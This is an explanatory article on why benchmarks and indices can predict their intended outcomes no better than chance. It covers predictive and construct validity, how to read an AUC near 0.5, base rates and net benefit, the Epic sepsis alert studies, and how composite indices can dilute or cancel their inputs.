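# Benchmarks that predict their intended outcome no better than chance

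## Benchmarks, outcomes and prediction at chance level

A benchmark is a fixed test or index whose score people use to compare AI systems, people or countries. The score usually stands in for an outcome outside the test that is harder to observe, such as how a language model will behave once customers have it, or how many people a country will lose in a pandemic. Psychologists call this outcome the "criterion". Researchers can check whether a score carries any information about its outcome by collecting both and comparing them.

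A widely used benchmark can carry almost no information about its intended outcome. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 language models through four standard tests of common sense, meaning everyday knowledge about objects, people and events, and through eight other tasks that should require the same kind of knowledge. The benchmark scores helped to predict results on some tasks. But on two, one about sarcasm and one about reading a speaker's emotions, forecasts that used the scores did worse than assigning every model the average result. On a task about implicature (what a speaker implies without stating it), several correlations were negative under one of the two scoring rules, so models with better benchmark scores tended to do worse.

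When a benchmark fails to predict its intended outcome, the benchmark or the measure of the outcome may be flawed.

### The terms, applied to a driving test

In the British practical driving test, an examiner records faults, and the candidate fails if the examiner judges that even one of them involved actual or potential danger. If the fault count is the benchmark and accidents after the test are the outcome, *predictive validity* is how well the count predicts the accidents. Baughan and Sexton, in *Do driving test errors predict accidents?*, compared faults with accidents in the first six months of driving and found no obvious pattern of more accidents among people with many faults. They answered their title's question "yes and no", so the study is far from conclusive evidence against the test.

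Strictly, a test is "predictive" when the outcome comes later than the test. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which set out much of this vocabulary, uses "concurrent" when the two come at about the same time. AI researchers are looser about the timing, and they also differ on what counts as an outcome. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses "predictive validity" only for whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. Gevers and Daelemans are less strict, since their outcomes are themselves tests.

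*Construct validity* is the separate question of whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure, in this case skill at driving. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the difference with an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support a claim about prediction. But if someone also claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead, and more evidence is needed. The scores should also agree with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, and be nearly unrelated to social class or career aims.

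A test can have either kind of validity without much of the other. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may well want a block test that predicts something the employer does care about. A driving test could measure control of a car very well and still fail to predict most accidents, if those depend on speeding, alcohol and mileage.

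Many AI benchmarks lack evidence of construct validity. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 53.4% of 445 benchmarks came with any such evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) states that few benchmarks, if any, have undergone this kind of validation. Both claims can be true, because a benchmark can offer some evidence of validity without having passed a proper check.

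*Incremental validity* is how much a test improves prediction beyond the measures already available. For new drivers, the obvious measures are age and experience. Youth and inexperience are the two key risk factors for accidents in this group, according to *Modelling the Relationship Between Practical Driving Test Faults and Collision Risk Post-Test*, which examines whether test faults add anything to what researchers already know about a driver. Baughan and Sexton found that people with more faults tended to be older and more cautious, and their age and caution may reduce their accidents. A real link between faults and accidents could then be hidden in the raw comparison but show up among drivers of the same age. Conversely, a benchmark may correlate with an outcome only because large, capable models do well on nearly everything, in which case it adds nothing for someone who already knows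 how capable the model is in general.

The fault count is a *single instrument*, one measure used alone. If the licensing agency also gives a written theory test and an eyesight check, the tests together form an *evaluation battery*, whether or not anyone adds up the results. If the agency weights the results and adds them into one number for "readiness to drive", it has built a *composite index*. The Italian Institute of Statistics (2024) contrasts such an index with a dashboard, which displays the indicators side by side. It gives the usual reason for combining indicators, which is that the concept has several dimensions and no individual indicator captures it. Governments mostly encounter composites as country rankings, in areas such as innovation or industrial competitiveness, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* gives technical guidelines for building these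 rankings. Whether a composite predicts better than its best component depends on the weights and on how much the components overlap.

### When the outcome is the weak part

Cronbach and Meehl describe a case in which the criterion is no more trustworthy than the test. A psychologist tests whether counting the dots on a figure in the Bender-Gestalt test indicates "compulsive rigidity" by comparing the results with psychiatrists' ratings of the same trait. One psychiatrist, asked why he rated an easy-going patient as rigid, says that the patient leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so when the test and the rating disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

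Accidents are also an imperfect measure of bad driving. Few people have one in any given six months, other road users cause some of them, and drivers may forget or hide them on a questionnaire. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed the test and never drove alone, presumably including some of the worst drivers. Finding no relationship under those conditions is weak evidence that faults on the test and dangerous driving are unrelated.

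Another possibility is that no available measure predicts the outcome. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, discuss the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 statistical models for predicting how 15-year-olds and their households were faring, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy and 0 is no better than predicting the average in the training data, the best models reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that such low scores could also result from too small a sample or from an important fact missing from the survey, and that one has to rule out both before concluding that lives are unpredictable. Researchers should check whether any other measure predicts an outcome better before they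 blame a benchmark for predicting it poorly.

### Two meanings of "near chance"

People use "near chance" for two different failures. One is a model scoring about as well on the test items as guessing would. On a multiple-choice test, the guessing level depends on the number of options. It is 50% on WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark with two options per question, about 33% on Social IQA, which has three, and 25% on HellaSwag, which has four. A model that scores 26% on HellaSwag has shown no sign that it can do the task.

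The other failure is a test whose scores do not predict the outcome, and here the models may be scoring 60%, 80% or 95%. If every model guesses, the differences between their scores are noise and cannot predict anything, so universal guessing does bring chance-level prediction with it. The implication does not run the other way. Imagine a licensing agency that replaced the road test with a long exam on the thermodynamics of engines. The exam could be hard, the marking careful and the questions free of errors. It could also be highly *reliable*, meaning that little of the variation in scores is measurement error, so that candidates would come out in nearly the same order if they sat it again. There would still be little reason to expect that order to match their accident records. (The real driving test has trouble even with reliability: Baughan and Sexton, in *Driving Tests*, report that a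 substantial proportion of candidates got a different result on a retest.)

For this reason, fixing a benchmark's questions does not necessarily improve its predictions. Gevers and Daelemans also tried reworked versions of their four commonsense tests, two with problem questions removed and two with the questions rephrased. The new versions predicted the further tasks no better than the originals did.

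A test with known flaws can also predict well. ImageNet is an image-recognition benchmark in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of its images have several plausible labels, though the benchmark accepts only one. Even so, when Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet-trained models on other image-classification tasks in 2019, the models ranked in almost the same order as on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set that same year. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but again kept their order. ImageNet scores were therefore useful for choosing between two image classifiers but misleading about the error rate to expect on new photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself, so a benchmark can only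 be called valid for a particular use.

### Putting a number on the match

When the outcome comes in degrees, the usual measure is a rank correlation such as Spearman's ρ, which compares the order of the cases on the benchmark with their order on the outcome. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when knowing one doesn't help to guess the other.

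Many outcomes are yes-or-no, such as whether a driver crashed. The standard measure for these is the AUC, or "area under the curve", where the curve plots a test's hits against its false alarms at every possible cut-off. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting a tie as half.

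That makes it possible to work out an AUC by hand. Suppose a safety test gives each of six AI systems a risk score, where higher means riskier. The three systems that later failed had scored 2, 5 and 6, and the three that did not had scored 3, 4 and 7. Pairing each system that failed with each one that did not gives nine pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the failed system had the higher score.

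| | Did not fail: 3 | Did not fail: 4 | Did not fail: 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failed: 2** | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Failed: 5** | right | right | wrong |
| **Failed: 6** | right | right | wrong |

Four of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 4/9, or 0.44. A test with no power to discriminate would average 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. With nine pairs and no ties, the AUC can only move in steps of one ninth, so 4/9 is as close to 0.5 as it can get. Six systems are far too few to tell a useless test from a fairly good one.

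The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the riskiest-looking survivor had scored 700 instead of 7, the table would be the same. The AUC also doesn't depend on how common failure is, which makes it convenient for comparing tests but can mislead someone deciding how to respond to a single alarm.

Hanley and McNeil give an example of a good score. One reader rated CT scans from 109 patients on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans form 2,958 abnormal-normal pairs, and the reader's ratings had an AUC of 0.893.

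### Comparing models, or checking answers

A correlation or an AUC also depends on what the cases are. An insurer who wants to know which of a thousand new drivers will crash might need only each driver's total number of faults on the driving test. An instructor who wants to know which manoeuvre a particular pupil will get wrong needs the list of that pupil's faults, because the cases are now manoeuvres rather than drivers.

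The same split appears in AI evaluation. A model's benchmark score is an average over its answers to individual questions, so it doesn't show which answers were wrong. Two models can each get eight out of ten questions right, with one missing the first two and the other the last two. Both score 80%, which doesn't help someone decide which answers to double-check. In *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions inside larger AI systems, small changes in the overall score concealed more frequent changes in the individual predictions.

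A measure that identifies a model's wrong answers can also fail to show which of two models is more accurate. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time, with 60% confidence when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Model B is right half the time, with 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Within each model, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly (an AUC of 1). But ranking the models by average confidence puts B, at 90%, above A, at 58%, even though A is more accurate.

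Researchers have built separate tools for predicting success on single questions and for predicting overall performance. *PredictaBoard* (2025) covers the first and distinguishes it from older work on scaling laws, which forecasts overall performance from quantities such as computing power. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes work in which a smaller language model learned to predict which questions a larger one would succeed on. The choice of level can also change which tool looks best. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked language models that judge other models' output, sometimes by their agreement with people on single answers and sometimes by how well they ordered whole systems. The rankings varied considerably between settings.

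The level of analysis also determines how much evidence there is. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, which is enough to measure one model's score precisely. But Gevers and Daelemans asked whether models that do better on HellaSwag also do better elsewhere, and for that they had 23 data points, one per model.

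## How to read an AUC close to 0.5

An AUC of 0.55 may come from a test that carries almost no information, or from a fairly good test that researchers tried on too few cases. To tell which, readers need to know how big a difference in scores an AUC of 0.55 represents and how much chance could have changed the result.

### From AUC to a difference in scores

The *standardised difference*, or d, is the gap between the mean scores of two groups in units of their common standard deviation. Here the groups are the cases with the outcome and the cases without it. If both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, then

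AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

The formula follows from the definition of the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. The first score minus the second has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2 rather than 1, because both scores vary. If this difference is normally distributed, the probability that it is above zero is Φ(d/√2).

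| d | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Psychologists often follow Jacob Cohen in calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even a "large" difference gives an AUC of only 0.71. At d = 0.5, about 31% of the cases without the outcome score above the average case with it. The conversion between d and AUC is unreliable if the scores are heavily skewed or one group is much more spread out than the other, but the AUC can still be read as a share of pairs.

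### How far luck can move it

If a score has nothing to do with the outcome, and there are no ties, the AUC has a standard error of

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases with and without the outcome. About 95% of results will fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5.

Gevers and Daelemans had 23 models. Suppose another study also has 23, of which 12 later do badly and 11 don't. The standard error of the AUC for a useless benchmark is then √(24/1584), or 0.123, which gives a margin of ±0.24, so such a benchmark could easily produce an AUC of 0.3 or 0.7. We could also conclude little from an observed AUC of exactly 0.5, because the true value could be 0.7, which would make the benchmark useful, or 0.3, which would mean that its scores tend to rank models in the wrong order.

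| Cases with the outcome | Cases without it | 95% margin around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | ±0.50 |
| 12 | 11 | ±0.24 |
| 10 | 9,990 | ±0.18 |
| 64 | 64 | ±0.10 |
| 256 | 256 | ±0.05 |

With three cases in each group, as in the earlier example of six AI systems, the margin of error covers the whole scale. The margin depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, so ten thousand cases do little to narrow it if only ten of them had the outcome, as is common with accidents and other rare harms.

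Anyone who wants to show that a benchmark is useless should first decide the lowest AUC that would be useful, then collect enough cases to rule it out. Ruling out an AUC of 0.6 takes roughly 64 cases with the outcome and 64 without it.

### What a weak score does with a rare outcome

Suppose a bank scores 10,000 transactions, of which 100 (1%) are fraudulent. The score has an AUC of 0.60, and the bank sets a cut-off that flags 10% of the honest transactions.

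An AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a d of 0.36. To flag 10% of the honest transactions, the cut-off has to be 1.28 standard deviations above their mean, which puts it 0.92 above the mean of the fraudulent ones. About 17.8% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, so the bank catches about 18 of the 100 frauds. It also flags 990 honest transactions, and fewer than 2% of its flags are right. Better scores improve on this, but not by as much as one might expect:

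| AUC | Frauds caught, out of 100 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 0.60 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.70 | 29 | 2.9% |
| 0.80 | 46 | 4.5% |
| 0.90 | 70 | 6.6% |

The figures in the last column are low mostly because the *base rate*, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, is low. If 30% of the transactions were fraudulent, 43% of those flagged by the score with an AUC of 0.60 at the same cut-off would be fraudulent.

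A *precision-recall curve* shows this. Precision is the share of flags that are right, recall is the share of outcomes that the flags catch, and the curve plots one against the other at every cut-off. A useless test has a precision equal to the base rate, so the baseline here is 1%, not the 0.5 used for AUC. Comparing precision-recall curves from datasets with different base rates is therefore misleading.

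A flag that is wrong 98% of the time can still be worth acting on. If checking a transaction costs £1 and catching a fraud saves £100, checking the 1,008 flagged transactions costs £1,008 and saves about £1,780, a gain of about £770. Checking all 10,000, or some at random, would only break even. If a check costs £2, acting on the flags loses the bank about £240, so it should ignore them. If a check costs 10p, the bank does best by checking every transaction, so it doesn't need the score.

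So a weak score helps when the action is cheap, but not cheap enough to take every time. The bank also gains less than 8p per transaction, so the score is only worth using if the bank handles a lot of transactions. The case is simpler if the bank has only enough staff to check about 1,000 transactions, because the score then raises the number of frauds they catch from 10 to 18 at almost no extra cost.

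*Net benefit* puts this reasoning into a formula:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and N the number of cases. p is the lowest probability of the outcome at which acting is worthwhile. For the bank, p is £1/£100, or 1%, so each false alarm costs one ninety-ninth of what a caught fraud is worth. The 990 false alarms cancel out 10 of the 18 frauds, which leaves a net benefit of about 8 frauds per 10,000 transactions. With £2 checks, p is 2% and the net benefit is negative. A *decision curve* plots net benefit over a range of values of p, alongside the net benefit of acting on every case and of acting on none.

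The AUC also doesn't measure *calibration*, which is how well a score's probabilities match what happens. If a score is well calibrated, about 2% of the transactions it gives a 2% risk turn out to be fraudulent. A programming error that halved every probability wouldn't change the AUC, which depends only on order, but a bank that checks everything above 2% would then check far fewer transactions. Conversely, because 1% of the transactions here are fraudulent, a forecast of 1% for every transaction is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

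In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for medical prediction. They recommend always reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases with and without the outcome.

### Below 0.5

An AUC below 0.5 means that cases with the outcome tended to have lower scores than cases without it. Someone may have coded the score backwards, for instance by entering a safety rating as a risk rating, or the relationship may be the reverse of what everyone assumed. In either case, reversing the scale changes an AUC of 0.30 into 0.70, so a test with an AUC of 0.30 is more informative than one with an AUC of 0.50.

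With few cases, an AUC below 0.5 is more likely to come from noise than from a reversed scale. A useless test scores below 0.5 half the time, so an analyst who reverses the scale whenever that happens will make useless tests look predictive. With 12 models in one group and 11 in the other, a useless benchmark would average an AUC of about 0.60 under this practice. An analyst who wants to reverse a score should check the reversed version on new cases.

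### What one AUC can miss

Even when a benchmark's AUC is exactly 0.5, its highest scores can still identify failures. Suppose that 100 AI systems later failed, and that 10 of them had higher risk scores than any system that didn't fail. The other 90 tended to score slightly lower than the systems that didn't fail, and outscored them in only 44.4% of pairs. The AUC is then 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.444, or 0.50. Yet an inspector who checked only the ten highest-scoring systems would find ten failures. The plot of scores by outcome that Van Calster and colleagues recommend would show this pattern.

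Combining different groups of cases can also produce a high AUC from a score that is useless within each group. Imagine 100 newer AI models, of which 90 fail, and 100 older ones, of which 10 fail. Every newer model has a higher risk score than every older one, but within each generation the scores are random. There are 100 × 100 pairs of a failed and a safe model:

- 8,100 pairs match a failed newer model with a safe older one, and all are in the right order.
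- 1,800 pairs match two models of the same generation, and half are in the right order.
- 100 pairs match a failed older model with a safe newer one, and none are in the right order.

The AUC is 0.90 when all generations are pooled but 0.50 within each one, so the score doesn't improve predictions for someone who already knows when each model came out.

Looking only within groups can be just as misleading. Wang, Hong and colleagues point out in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* that clinicians usually apply the same cut-off to everyone. A model could rank the patients within each group correctly but give one whole group scores that are too low, so too few people in that group would get treatment. Their alternative measure compares the members of a group with the whole population. When they applied it to PREVENT, an equation for predicting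 cardiovascular disease, they found differences between groups that the within-group figures had not shown.

### Is 0.7 "acceptable"?

Hosmer and Lemeshow's textbook on logistic regression popularised a scale on which an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 is "acceptable" and 0.8 to 0.9 is "excellent". Researchers in many fields now treat 0.7 as a pass mark.

Labelling AUCs as "moderate" or "high" is a poor habit, because the same AUC can be good enough for one use and far too low for another. With an AUC of 0.70 and the bank's cut-off, 2.9% of flags are correct when 1% of transactions are fraudulent, and 56% are correct when 30% are fraudulent. Researchers also disagree on the labels. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review of models that predict deaths from a severe complication of infection, describes a pooled AUC of 0.794 as "moderate". *Development and validation of a nutrition-integrated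 nomogram for predicting 28-day mortality* describes 0.823 as "high predictive accuracy" for a similar purpose. The 0.823 came from only 60 patients who died and 60 who survived, and its 95% interval, 0.758 to 0.907, includes 0.794. Comparing a score with the best existing way of predicting the same outcome, and considering the consequences of acting on it, is more informative than a label.

In 2009, the statistician David Hand objected to comparing tests by AUC at all. Using a test to make decisions requires a cut-off, and the best one depends on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. Hand showed that the AUC amounts to an average of the losses at the best cut-offs, taken over many possible ratios between the harms of the two errors. But the weight on each ratio depends on how the test's own scores are distributed. Comparing two tests by AUC can therefore amount to assuming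 that misses are serious under one test and minor under the other, even though the same hospital would be using them on the same patients. Hand proposed the H-measure, which uses the same weights for every test.

Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that the problem comes from assuming that people always choose the best cut-off given how serious each kind of error is. If one instead averages evenly over every share of cases that someone might flag, the AUC tracks the expected loss in the same way for every test. A simpler defence is that counting correctly ordered pairs doesn't require weighing one kind of error against another. That defence works when the question is whether a score carries any information about an outcome, but it doesn't help a hospital that must choose between two alarms and knows roughly how serious a missed case is. The hospital should compare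 the alarms at the cut-offs it would use.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and it contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model to predict it. The model gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and staff received an alert when the score passed a cut-off the hospital had chosen. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which is "acceptable" to "excellent" on the textbook scale.

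Epic had not published a detailed account of its sepsis model that outsiders could check against their own patients, so researchers at the University of Michigan tested it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model produced alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Patients with an alert had a 12% chance of developing sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight of them to find one case.

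The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from how each side defined the outcome. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that this trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

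Wong and colleagues had counted the model's scores up to when a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. But doctors often begin treatment before then, and an alert is not much use to a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors acted. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

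| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the share of correct flags is about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so flagging patients at random would have worked as well. With this many patients the AUC's 95% interval is narrow, 0.46 to 0.48, so noise doesn't explain the result below 0.5. But the difference is tiny (a d of about −0.1) and doesn't show that low scores are a warning sign. It may be a by-product of the method. Kamran and colleagues gave each patient the highest score from the period they were counting, and a longer period gives more chances of a high score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within about five hours,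 which left the model little time to score them.

Kamran and colleagues think much of the apparent accuracy of Epic's model came from the doctors. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. They also tested a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC was 0.60 before patients met the criteria and 0.51 before any order. Epic's model fell further, which fits their explanation. But the simple model was also barely better than chance at the earlier point, so part of the problem was the lack of data so early in a stay.

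Epic responded, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that other organisations had published evidence of the model's positive effect on patients. An AUC of 0.47 before treatment doesn't rule this out, because an alert might still prompt a doctor who has already ordered a test to order antibiotics sooner. However, Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model.

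A model that predicts sepsis well before a patient meets the formal criteria may still do so later than clinicians would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the onset of sepsis under Sepsis-3, a standard definition that developers often use to train these models.

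Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including Michigan's. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, or from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the doctors' first orders. The new version beat the old one at every site. So the earlier result near 0.5 did not mean that sepsis is impossible to predict before doctors notice it.

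Readers have reason to discount these figures somewhat. The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. Staff also received the new alerts during the study. An alert could lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. And with the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

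According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original version of the Epic Sepsis Model in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the model, with very large differences between sites. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies reviewed had mostly tested its first-generation models.

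The most recent test of the new version produced very different AUCs from the same patients. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston that had not adjusted the model to their patients. They first gave each patient a single score, which was the highest in the 8 hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86. But a doctor who sees an alert doesn't know whether onset is 8 hours away, so they also tested, for each hour of each stay, whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next 8 hours. The average AUC was then 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

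Wong and colleagues made a similar check in their 2026 study, looking 12 hours ahead from each score, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Their hospitals had adjusted the model, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Pooling scores from different hours of a stay may account for more. Both high scores and sepsis were most common early in a stay, so a score can raise the pooled AUC simply by being higher in the first hours than on the third day. Tuttle and colleagues removed this effect by calculating the AUC separately for each hour and then averaging.

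Many hospitals mute further alerts for a while after one goes off, to spare the staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an 8-hour silence, the average AUC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that patients who are going to develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, which then silences the alerts that would have come at the right time.

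## When a composite index predicts better or worse than its best input

The Epic sepsis model is a composite because it combines many entries in a patient's record into one score. Country rankings and the single indices on AI leaderboards are also composites. People build composites hoping that several imperfect inputs will together predict an outcome better than any one of them. Sometimes they do, but a composite can also predict worse than its best input, and it can have an AUC of exactly 0.5 even when every input is informative.

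### The AUC of a weighted sum

Suppose an index has k inputs, x₁ to xₖ, each rescaled so that its standard deviation is 1 among the cases with the outcome and also among the cases without it. Let δ₁ to δₖ be the inputs' standardised differences, meaning the d that each input has on its own. The index is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where w₁ to wₖ are the weights. Its AUC depends on its own d.

The gap between the two groups' means is easy to find, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. It equals w₁δ₁ + … + wₖδₖ, or w′δ in matrix notation. The variance of S within a group also depends on the correlations between the inputs, because inputs that rise and fall together make the sum vary more. It equals the total of wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ over every pair of inputs i and j, where rᵢⱼ is their correlation and each input has a correlation of 1 with itself. In matrix notation this is w′Σw, where Σ is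 the table of correlations. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

d = w′δ / √(w′Σw)

and the AUC is Φ(d/√2), as for a single test, if the index follows a bell curve in each group. With two equally weighted inputs, the formula becomes d = (δ₁ + δ₂)/√(2 + 2r). Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes nothing, so adding the inputs and averaging them give the same AUC.

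The correlations in Σ are those within each group. They exclude the correlation that two predictive inputs have across the whole sample because both are higher in cases with the outcome. The formula also assumes the correlations are the same in both groups.

To find the best weights, let u = Σ^½w and v = Σ^−½δ, where Σ^½ is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. Then w′δ = u′v and w′Σw = u′u, so d = u′v/√(u′u). That is the length of v times the cosine of the angle between u and v. A cosine can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 when u and v point in the same direction. The largest possible d, written D, is therefore the length of v:

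D² = δ′Σ⁻¹δ

The weights that achieve it, w = Σ⁻¹δ, are those of Ronald Fisher's discriminant function, which dates from the 1930s. *Entropy Methods on Finding Optimal Linear Combinations with an Application to Biomarkers* lists Fisher's method among the earlier ways of combining medical markers. If the inputs are uncorrelated, D² is δ₁² + … + δₖ², and each input's best weight is proportional to its δ.

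A composite with the best possible weights predicts at least as well as its best input, because one option is to put all the weight on that input. This is guaranteed only if the best weights are known exactly.

An input that doesn't predict the outcome by itself can make a composite better or worse, depending on its weight. In a made-up example, errors on a written theory test predict later accidents with d = 1, an AUC of 0.76, and some of these errors come from misreading the questions. Errors on a separate reading test are unrelated to accidents (d = 0) but have a correlation of 0.6 with errors on the theory test. Adding the two error counts with equal weights lowers the AUC to 0.65. The best weights, 1 for the theory test and −0.6 for the reading test, raise the AUC to 0.81 because they remove some of the errors that were due to reading.

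### Four cases

The table applies the formula to four sets of inputs. Each column gives an AUC, and inputs are uncorrelated unless the table states otherwise.

| Case | Inputs | Best input alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | One with AUC 0.80, nine useless | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Cancellation | One with d = +0.8, one with d = −0.8 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Accumulation | Ten with d = 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
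| Redundancy | Ten with d = 0.3, correlated at 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

In *dilution*, the useless inputs add noise but no signal. An AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a d of 1.19. Adding nine useless inputs leaves the gap between the groups at 1.19 but raises the standard deviation from 1 to √10, so d falls to 0.38. Adding one useless input lowers the AUC from 0.80 to 0.72, and adding three lowers it to 0.66.

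Adding an input that has some predictive value can still make a composite index predict worse than its best input alone. With two equally weighted inputs, the composite beats the stronger one only if the ratio of the weaker input's strength to the stronger's, δ₂/δ₁, is greater than √(2 + 2r) − 1, where r is the correlation between them. The weaker input must be more than about 41% as strong as the other when they are uncorrelated, 73% when they correlate at 0.5, and 90% when they correlate at 0.8.

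Research on frailty in old age offers a real case that resembles dilution. Chao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Hierarchical Appraisal and Reporting Tool for Composite Measures (CHAOS)*, describe earlier work in which they combined the symptoms that doctors use to diagnose frailty, four at a time, into 976,676 indices and tested whether these predicted death. The largest effects came mainly from one input, cognitive impairment, which had a larger effect alone than in any of those combinations. Effect sizes can depend on a score's units, so this comparison is less clean than one between AUCs. Chao and colleagues also claim that composites are "mathematically" less likely than their inputs to predict mortality well, but the accumulation case shows that the formula doesn't support such a general claim.

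*Cancellation* happens when a composite adds two inputs that are related to the outcome in opposite directions. Gaps of +0.8 and −0.8 between the groups sum to zero, so the composite predicts no better than chance, although each input separates the groups fairly well. Reversing the scale of the second input before adding gives a gap of 1.6 and a standard deviation of √2, so d is 1.13 and the AUC is 0.79. Partial cancellation is harder to notice because the composite still predicts better than chance. In their proposed checklist for composite measures, Chao and colleagues ask whether the builders have shown that they are not summing opposite variables.

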